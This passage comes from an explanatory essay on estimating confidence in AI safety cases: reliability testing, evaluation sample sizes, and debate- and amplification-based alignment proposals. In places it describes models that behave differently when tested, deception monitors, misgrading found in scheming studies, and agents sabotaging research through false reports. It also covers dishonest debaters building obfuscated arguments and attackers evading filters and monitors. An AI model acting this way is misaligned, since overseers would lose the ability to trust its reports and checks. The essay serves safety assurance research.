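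When doubts depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram showing which uncertain facts influence others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each fact. They apply it to a program that has passed its tests. A wrong specification can mislead both the programmers and whoever decides which test results count as correct, so the tests may miss a fault. Using made-up probabilities, they find that a faulty program passes 33% of the time, and that passing the tests raises confidence in the program only from 98.5% to 99.5%. If the developers first check that the specification is easy to test, a faulty program passes only 13% of the time.

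The network shows the shared cause only if someone has thought to include it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software can't derive these dependencies from the safety case, because the case doesn't contain them. When assessors don't know how two kinds of evidence are related, the cautious choice is to use only the stronger one.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, tested 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. They made small changes to examples from the methods' inventors and found that every method could give implausible results. In one example, described by Bloomfield and Rushby, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated each hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from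 90.0% to 86.4%.

Averaging can also hide a weak premise. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an author splits the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method calculates confidence only after assessors have judged the argument sound. They would reject an argument that depends on a hazard list with a confidence of 0.01%. They add that ten small test campaigns should each get less confidence than one large campaign, so dividing the evidence shouldn't raise the average much.

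The reply deals well with the extreme examples. It is less convincing when an assessor accepts a subclaim as true but has only 80% confidence in it, since averaging it with many stronger subclaims will still hide the weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also checking such cases with the older methods, because a weak premise strongly affects their results. The reply also doesn't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for, which would require experiments or a record of how often claims with a calculated confidence of 95% turned out to be true.

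Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to its failure. But they also mention the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on far too optimistic numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. In 2024, they wrote that the absolute values from their earlier methods meant little and that assessors should use these values to compare arguments or find weak points.

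Most practitioners assess their confidence in a safety case without numerical methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. All 19 used reviews by colleagues or independent experts, 12 used defeaters, and 9 used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

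Thirteen of the 19 viewed numerical methods negatively, and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs. Others expected trouble explaining to a regulator where a figure like 86% came from. One worry was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, and at least 11 of the 13 critics had never used a numerical method on a real system. The person who viewed the methods positively had used one on a real system, and found that experts could usefully react to an initial estimate and revise it.

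Looking for defeaters, or reasons why a safety case might be wrong, produced more concrete results. One participant's organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of its product. When it searched systematically for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. The participants didn't regard this method as complete either, because it has no clear rule for when to stop searching.

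### When the argument itself may be wrong

Assessors can give a probability to each premise they have listed, but the argument may also contain a mistake or omit a premise. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very small risks. The total probability of a disaster is

P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose the estimated risk of disaster in a safety argument is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the estimate. Making the calculation inside the argument more precise wouldn't reduce the risk from a flaw.

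Expert calculations sometimes fail in this way. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A more exact calculation based on the same assumption would have been just as wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a version of the same formula in their method. An assessor can also count a possible flaw in the argument as one more doubt in the sum. If there is a 3% chance that a safety case omits something essential, the argument alone can't justify more than 97% confidence, however good the evidence for its stated premises.

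A defender can reply that a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. Suppose the system would have an 80% chance of being safe even if the argument were flawed, and a 99% chance if it were sound. The overall confidence is then

0.97 × 99% + 0.03 × 80% = 98.4%.

The 80% needs support from outside the argument, such as a long record of safe use. New AI systems often have no such record.

A rough lower limit on the chance of a flaw can be enough to reject an extreme claim, despite the objection that any such estimate may itself be wrong, which seems to start an endless regress. If reviewers find serious errors in one in 100 comparable safety cases, an assessor has little reason to accept a claimed risk of one in a billion from a similar case without strong independent evidence.

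### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look far too unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

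One unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecast was wrong, but multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make an outcome look too unlikely. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown unexpected strength, so the chance of surviving later ones should rise. If the six probabilities were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the candidate's overall chance would be 14%. People may also hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, which makes the product fall with every stage they add, and they may overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip some stages.

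In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, the developer can meet the seven-day deadline even if one of the three subclaims is false. The subclaims allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutdown. If detection took two days, revision three and shutdown one, the first subclaim would be false, but the developer would still meet the deadline. So even if the 0.22 calculated from the subclaims is exactly the probability that all three are true, it is too low as an estimate of the probability of meeting the deadline. An assessor could get a better estimate by working with the total time instead of a separate limit for each activity.

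Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct, not fallacious, when each probability takes the earlier stages into account and every route to the outcome goes through all the stages. Someone who thinks a result is too low should be able to name a dependence or a route that the calculation left out. People can also overestimate a claim's probability when they refuse to break it into stages. In an experiment that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, people read about Linda, a former student activist. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, although the first cannot be more likely than the second. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people were judging how well the description supported each statement, rather than its probability. Even so, an assessor who judged support instead of probability would be too confident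 in a detailed and plausible safety case.

In a safety case, the fallacy is most dangerous when the stages are failures that must all happen before an accident. Suppose an attacker can do harm only if an AI model gives dangerous help, a filter misses it, a monitor misses it, and staff respond too late. If each has a 10% chance, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.01%. But an attacker who can fool the filter may also be good at fooling the monitor and delaying the staff. If the last two probabilities are each 50% once the filter has failed, the risk is 0.25%, or 25 times as high. An attacker who steals the model and runs it elsewhere avoids the last three barriers, so the assessor has to add that risk separately.

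## Showing by test that the error per step is small enough

An assessor needs evidence to be 99% confident in a claim about an error rate, and testing is the most direct source. Developers first have to turn their target for the whole task into a requirement on each step.

Suppose an agent's task takes 1,000 steps, and its developers accept a 1% chance that at least one step goes seriously wrong. Let ε be the probability that a step goes seriously wrong, averaged over the states the agent meets in use. By the union bound, it is enough for ε to be at most 0.01/1,000 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

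Longer runs need a smaller ε. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It receives ten inputs per second, or 360,000 per flight, so it can fail on at most about three inputs in 10¹⁵.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

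(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If the true rate is above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 such tests will come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the assessor believed before the test, so a clean result doesn't necessarily make that probability 95%.

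Showing that ε is at most 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and the developers would then need about 470,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

They can spend 300,000 steps of testing in two ways:

| | 300,000 single steps | 300 whole runs of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% limit from the test | 0.001% per step | 1% per run |
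| Limit for a 1,000-step task | 1%, by the union bound | 1%, directly |
| What has to be independent | the steps | the runs |
| Limit for a 2,000-step task | 2%, if the later steps are no riskier | none |

Testing whole runs takes the same amount of work but needs a weaker assumption. Suppose a robot's camera is misaligned in 2% of runs, and every step in those runs fails. If testers collect their 300,000 steps from ten very long runs, there is an 82% chance that the camera is fine in all ten. They would then report that the error rate is at most 0.001% when it is really 2%. With 300 separate runs, the chance of missing the problem is 0.2%.

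A correlation between steps that is too small to notice can also undermine a per-step claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction for trials that come in groups, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. If steps from the same 1,000-step run have a correlation of 0.01, then 300,000 steps count as only about 27,000 independent ones, and the limit on ε is 11 times as high. The correction is approximate.

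Only the per-step evidence applies to longer tasks, and only on the assumption that steps 1,001 to 2,000 are no harder than the tested ones. That assumption may not hold, because in Zhao's experiments models made more mistakes on identical calculations when more steps followed.

When a task has several different kinds of step, adding up their separate limits is too pessimistic. Suppose each of ten kinds passes 1,000 tests. The 95% limit on each one's failure probability is 0.3%, and the ten limits add up to 3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits like this compounds the pessimism. If the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in all 10,000 is about e^(−1,000S), where S is the sum of the ten failure probabilities. The 95% limit on S is therefore 0.3%, the same as from 1,000 whole runs. But each step has to be tested on the kinds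 of input that the earlier steps give it.

### Sample sizes in AI evaluations

Kaur calculates how many prompts a safety test needs so that a model with a given rate of harmful answers has less than a 5% chance of passing, which means answering every prompt harmlessly. The test needs 299 prompts for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 299,572 for 0.001%. Of the eight widely used sets of test prompts that Kaur examined, seven are large enough for the 1% rate and none for the 0.1% rate. A model with a 0.1% rate would pass AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, 59% of the time. Passing AdvBench still shows, with 95% confidence, that a model's rate is at most 0.57%.

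The required number also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 0.1% and "acceptable" means 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204 clean prompts. If both rates are a tenth as high, the regulator needs 92,097.

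Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give examples from AI developers' own evaluations. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. A 2025 study of scheming found no deliberate misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini. By the rule of three, the misgrading rate could be as high as 0.11%. If an agent faced that risk at each of 1,000 steps, the union bound would exceed 100% and give no useful limit.

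Sampling each prompt more than once helps only with common failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three answers per prompt, because the verdict from three answers matched the majority verdict from 20 for 95% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for a single answer. But a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe even if the model gives a harmful answer one time in 20. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a test with ten answers per prompt will usually miss harmful answers that have a probability of one in a million.

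Reichherzer and colleagues propose a way to estimate such rates with less testing when developers have used extra training (fine-tuning) to suppress a failure. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model gives to each token. The method reverses that change and keeps shifting the probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate there, calculates how quickly the rate changes with the size of the shift, and extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, it could estimate rates down to about 10⁻⁵. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

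A factor of three can decide whether a system meets its target, since an estimate of 10⁻⁵ per step could then mean a 3% risk over 1,000 steps instead of 1%. The method also needs the token probabilities of both models and a precise definition of the failure, so it can't find failures that nobody has thought of. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to the far larger number of queries in use, but relies on future queries being like the tested ones.

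### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

The flight software in Butler and Finelli's example would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't close this gap. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes tests of a command and control program. After 40 failures and repairs, testing had taken 22 times as long as the program's estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it had taken 70 times as long. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

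Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a period t₀ without failure. The probability of surviving a further period t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Applied to steps, this means that after 300,000 clean steps, there is a 99.7% chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, but only a 50% chance that the next 300,000 will be.

Software agents are easier to test than aircraft because developers can run many copies quickly. At 1,000 steps per second, 300,000 steps take five minutes, if a program can judge the results. But limiting the risk over a 1,000-step task to one in a billion requires an ε of 10⁻¹² and three trillion clean steps, which would take 95 years at the same speed. Testing alone can therefore support a 1% limit for a long task, but not the limits people usually want for catastrophes.

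### Combining tests with prior confidence

An assessor may have reasons for confidence before any tests, such as a simple design or a proof about part of the code. Bayesian methods express this confidence as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only the probabilities of a few ranges of failure rates. They calculate the worst result compatible with those probabilities.

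Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program can never fail, and has no view about its failure rate if it can. After any number of trials without failure, the probability that the same number of further trials will also be free of failures is at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for an observer with no prior opinion. A single failure would remove this advantage, because it would prove that the program can fail. Such a prior may be reasonable for a ten-line program that blocks the deletion of backups, but it is hard to justify for a large neural network.

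Without a strong prior, a cautious assessor needs far more trials than a less cautious one. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor wants 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will go well. An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand needs 4,602 failure-free trials. One who assumes only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rate needs between about 39,000 and 47,000.

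Evidence from earlier use can count too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new setting with less exposure to adverse conditions. In the new setting, 200 clean scenarios alone give 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 90%.

Developers can also start with a small deployment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new type of aircraft needs enough evidence only for its first six months, when few are flying. If all goes well, those flights become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping. The first users bear the greatest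 uncertainty, so the approach suits systems whose failures society can survive and learn from.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that if there is some doubt about whether the tests are independent, confidence can first rise and then fall as clean results accumulate, because a perfect record increasingly suggests that the tests are too easy or that the checking misses failures. In their example of a nuclear safety system, the assessor is initially 70% confident that the software has no faults and sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The confidence the method can guarantee then levels off at about 93%, however many tests follow. A few isolated failures can eventually justify more confidence than a perfect record, since they show that the tests can detect a fault.

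### Why a sound test can still mislead

A 95% limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose an agent mishandles every request in one language, and that language makes up one in a million test cases. The agent has about a 74% chance of passing all 300,000 tests, but it will fail on 1% of requests from a customer who uses that language 1% of the time. Kaur found that prompts in two public safety tests were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks.

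Attackers search for inputs that defeat an agent's safeguards. If one request in 100,000 does so, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. It therefore makes sense to count a whole attempt by a skilled attacker as one trial, and Kaur counts a hundred prompts that build on one another as a single trial. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. With fixed prompts, it takes about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. To justify the 90% figure, testers have to try the same attack on a model they know to be unsafe.

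Systems also change after testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault and make a program much less reliable. An AI agent's model, instructions or tools may be replaced within months, and the old test results apply only if the developers can show that the change did no harm. Kaur also warns that if a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested, a test with no failures is weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

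### Evidence for the assumptions behind a growth bound

Bounds on drift and imitation error need more than a low failure rate in tests. Some, such as the simulation lemma in its usual form, require a small error in every state the system can reach. Random testing can't establish this, because errors in rare states barely affect the average.

Developers can test every state if there are few enough. If the states vary continuously, developers can test a grid of them and prove that the error changes little between neighbouring points, but ten values for each of a robot's six joint angles already make a million points. Developers can instead make the system stop whenever it enters an unfamiliar state. They then have to measure how often it fails to detect that a state is unfamiliar, using states that the system itself reaches.

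Recoverability limits how much harm one wrong action can do if an expert then takes over. Testers can measure this harm by making the system take wrong actions on purpose and handing control to the expert or a backup controller. If the backup recovers with little harm from all 300 randomly chosen mistakes, at most about 1% of mistakes of that kind are likely to be worse. But the bound depends on the greatest harm a mistake can do, and the sample may not include a rare disaster. Engineers therefore also have to search the design for irreversible actions, such as sending money or venting a gas.

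To test whether a system damps errors, developers can disturb it slightly and compare the run with an undisturbed one. The learned policy has to be in control during this test, because it can destabilise a machine that is stable on its own. The disturbances should be as large as the policy's real errors, and the runs should last as long as the safety claim requires. If developers know the machine's equations of motion, a proof of stability covers more cases than a sample of disturbances.

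Tests can refute the assumption that the model class contains the truth, but they can't confirm it. If more data no longer reduces the error but a larger model does, the smaller class was probably too limited, and the larger one may be too. Developers can avoid relying on this assumption by measuring the error rate of the finished system, which is valid whatever class the model came from.

If an assessor has a 5% doubt about each of these four assumptions, those doubts could add up to a 20% doubt about the bound. Tests of whole runs don't depend on any of these assumptions, so they are usually better evidence when developers can do enough of them.

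### Certificates, monitoring and resets

Developers can also redesign a system so that an error affects fewer later steps. One way is to require a certificate for each step, meaning evidence that a simple program can check. For example, a certificate could be a proof that a planned movement avoids every obstacle on a map. The system takes the step only if the check succeeds. If an agent proposes a wrong step once in 1,000 and the checker misses one in 100 of these, ε falls to 10⁻⁵.

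That calculation is valid only if the miss rate applies to the agent's own mistakes. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, once per second, where each version fails on one input in a million. The voting system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour if the versions fail independently, but the chance could be as high as about 1% if they don't. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. A language model that checks another language model may have the same weakness.

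A checker simple enough to be free of faults gives much stronger assurance. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a checker never accepts a wrong step, and assumes that otherwise it would accept all of them. The risk from wrong steps is then at most 1%, even over a million steps, because the same 1% doubt about the checker covers every step. But a movement certified to avoid every obstacle on a map could still hit a child who isn't on the map.

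Checking every step takes time and computing power, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a certificate. For example, no simple program can check that an email isn't misleading. Developers can instead monitor the system and switch to a fallback when they see signs of trouble. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions a self-driving vehicle design with a doer, a checker and a fallback. Even a monitor that detects problems in time raises false alarms. If it raises one per 1,000 steps on average, it will interrupt about 63% of 1,000-step runs at least once.

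A reset returns the system to a known state, for example by restoring a database or moving a robot arm to its starting position. Suppose a copy of an expert makes a first mistake with probability 0.0001 per step, and then loses one unit at every step until the run ends. Over 1,000 steps, the expected loss is about 50. Resetting every 100 steps creates ten runs with an expected loss of about 0.5 each, so the total falls to about 5. The chance of at least one mistake is still nearly 10%, so resets don't help when the first mistake is already a disaster.

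Resets also make test results easier to extend. Salako and Zhao note that it makes sense to treat uses of a system as independent if they are rare and the system and its surroundings are reset in between. Developers could then test segments of 100 steps. For a 1% limit over ten segments, they would need 3,000 clean segments, which is again 300,000 steps. But they could now use the same evidence to support a 2% limit over twenty segments, provided that the later segments have similar inputs and each reset clears the agent's files and memory.

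Clearing an agent's memory removes its record of earlier mistakes, which might otherwise lead to more, but it also removes useful information. The agent may repeat work or lose a constraint that the user gave it at the start. A reset also can't undo effects outside the system, such as an email or payment that the agent has already sent.

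## Alignment proposals that chain approximate steps

Some proposals for training AI systems to do what people intend rely on long chains of approximate steps. People can't directly judge an answer that took a powerful system millions of steps to produce, so these proposals divide the judgement into small steps that a person or a trusted model can handle. Each step is slightly unreliable, so the proposals need a way to stop the errors from adding up.

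### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to its own copy of a model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the final answers of this team. In the next round, copies of the new model form a more capable team.

Suppose a team consists of ten copies of a model, each copy independently gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and one bad answer spoils the team's result. The team then fails 9.6% of the time. A model that imitates the team perfectly has the same failure rate, so a team of ten copies of that model fails 63% of the time, and the team after that nearly always fails. A better starting model only delays this. If each copy in the first team fails one time in a million, the sixth team fails 63% of the time.

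The failure rate grows exponentially with the number of rounds because the amount of work does. The sixth team's answer stands in for a million calls to the original model, and the union bound applies to all of them. Imitation also adds error. If the new model's answer differs from the team's with probability δ, a failure rate of ε becomes at most 10ε + δ after one round, which is the damping recursion with L = 10.

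Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, to offset this growth. It turns a model that usually works into a slower system that fails less often. In the simplest version, three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an answer. They then vote on which answers they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

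Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time and two good copies always outvote a bad one. The group then fails only if at least two copies fail. If failures are independent, the probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

If the three copies always fail together, the group fails 1% of the time, as often as a single copy. Voting can even raise the failure rate. The copies' failure rates add up to 3%, and a wrong result takes two failures, so the group can fail up to 1.5% of the time if failures always come in pairs.

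If failures are independent, developers could alternate between voting and amplification indefinitely. Voting lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%, amplification with a team of ten raises it to 0.3%, and the next cycle of both steps ends at 0.03%. If we ignore imitation error, the rate falls in every cycle when it starts below about 3.5%, and otherwise rises. If failures are correlated in the worst possible way, each cycle multiplies a small failure rate by about 15.

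Christiano thought voting would more likely reduce failures by a constant factor, because good copies will sometimes disagree or miss a bad proposal. If each vote only halves the failure rate, offsetting one round with ten copies takes four nested votes, or 81 calls to the model.

Open-ended tasks are harder to vote on than arithmetic because there may be many good answers. Suppose each copy of a model picks at random from 99 good plans and one bad one. If the copies can't recognise each other's good plans, voting can't filter out the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%. In a long task, three copies may also start with three different good plans. Taking the first step of one plan makes the group depend on the copy that proposed it, and if that copy fails later, the others may not know how to continue. To avoid this, the copies would need to agree on a plan that any of them could carry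 out.

The scheme also assumes that the copies are about equally capable. With three copies, there is a nearly 3% chance that at least one is bad, and a bad copy much more capable than the others could persuade them. Discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the question, so voting makes the system more reliable but less capable. The system improves overall only if amplification gains more capability for each tenfold rise in failures than voting loses for each tenfold fall. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain.

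A more basic objection is that the chance of failure depends on the question. Voting makes failure more likely on questions that each copy usually gets wrong, such as the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem. But voting relies on copies failing independently, and copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so their failures are least likely to be independent on the questions where the model is weakest.

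Occasional mistakes do less damage if the team grades answers instead of providing them. An imitator trained on a team that fails 1% of the time learns to fail 1% of the time. If the team instead grades answers from 0 to 1 and gives a wrong grade 1% of the time, the errors change the average grade of any answer by at most 0.01, so a terrible answer still scores badly. This only holds if the mistakes are spread evenly across answers. If the team always approves one kind of bad answer, the model will learn to produce it.

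### Debate and flaws that nobody can locate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

In a recursive debate, the debaters narrow a large disagreement to a small one. If one debater presents an argument of a million steps, the other disputes half of it, then half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check, so the judge's error rate applies to one step instead of a million. For example, a dispute about a large change to a program might come down to which version of a library is installed.

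This requires the honest debater to know which half contains the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these is false but doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they couldn't find a way to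 tell the obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones.

A debater can repeat two steps to build an argument whose flaws are hard to locate. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. Then it argues that the subclaim supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, but even the debater may not know which.

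Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. An opponent that chooses its path at random reaches the flaw in about one debate out of 1,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 debates to distinguish this argument with 95% confidence from an honest one, in which every step the judge checks is correct. Checking all 1,000 steps would take less work.

Honest arguments also became long. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. If an argument needs 60 such claims, 1% doubt about each could add up to 60% doubt about the whole argument.

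They conclude that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by such an argument, and that iterated amplification may have the same limitation.

Debaters could avoid hidden flaws by writing out every step in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own computation is short. If the argument's length grows with the square of the computation's length, a million-step computation requires a trillion written steps.

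### The prover–estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second debater an easier job. Instead of finding the flaw, it estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if its answer matches one drawn at random using this probability.
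2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true and false subclaims, and works out the answer they imply. The prover gains if the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. The estimator's payoff is the opposite.
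5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a probability of 90% and the prover labels this too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, the prover gains 0.3 times the stake on average.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with rejecting the whole argument. The prover can't gain by calling any of these probabilities too high or too low, because 90% is correct for each subclaim as far as either system can tell.

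An honest prover needs an argument that is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if a probability of error of at most ε in each subclaim causes a probability of error of at most ρε in the claim above. The errors can be correlated in any way. For ε = 1%:

| What the claim requires | ρ | Highest probability of error |
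|---|---|---|
| At least two of three correct answers | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| A majority of studies in favour, when two thirds are | 4 | 4% |
| Ten correct steps out of ten | 10 | 10% |

The first row is the worst case for a vote of three copies, and the last is the union bound. The second row is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of judging whether most studies support a drug. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, however many studies there are.

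Like L in the damping recursion, ρ multiplies errors at every level of the argument. With five levels, ρ = 4 allows errors to grow by a factor of 1,024. If each claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ = 10 and the factor is 100,000, which is also the number of claims at the bottom level. An argument can't damp errors under this definition, because ρ is at least 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims.

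Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, if the prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly, answering honestly guarantees it a certain minimum average payoff, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, including one that uses obfuscated arguments, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff close to that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. If each claim has few subclaims, this estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. To get the highest payoff, a prover should therefore answer correctly.

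The result's requirements would be hard to meet in practice. For d levels, the minimum payoff is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels. The proof then guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions at equilibrium only if each of its two conditions, stability and the ability to answer the subclaims, fails on at most one question in about 410,000. Training also has to bring both systems within about 0.0000024 of their best payoffs. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

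Critics can also object that the protocol doesn't solve the original problem of telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because it rejects both if they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest using software to check mathematical proofs, which are typically unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. For other questions, many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but a judge may not notice that the evidence shares a flaw.

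Human judgement is another weak point because the guarantee defines correctness by the judge's answers, so it offers no protection against a mistake that the judge makes consistently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. An earlier version of their paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. A safety case that relied on the earlier theorem would have had a flaw that doubts about its listed premises did not account for.

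### Errors that remain during deployment

Even successful debate training would leave some wrong answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. It argues that debate can make the agent mostly honest. To handle the remaining errors, it also relies on the claims that continued training during deployment will keep the agent from becoming much less honest and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

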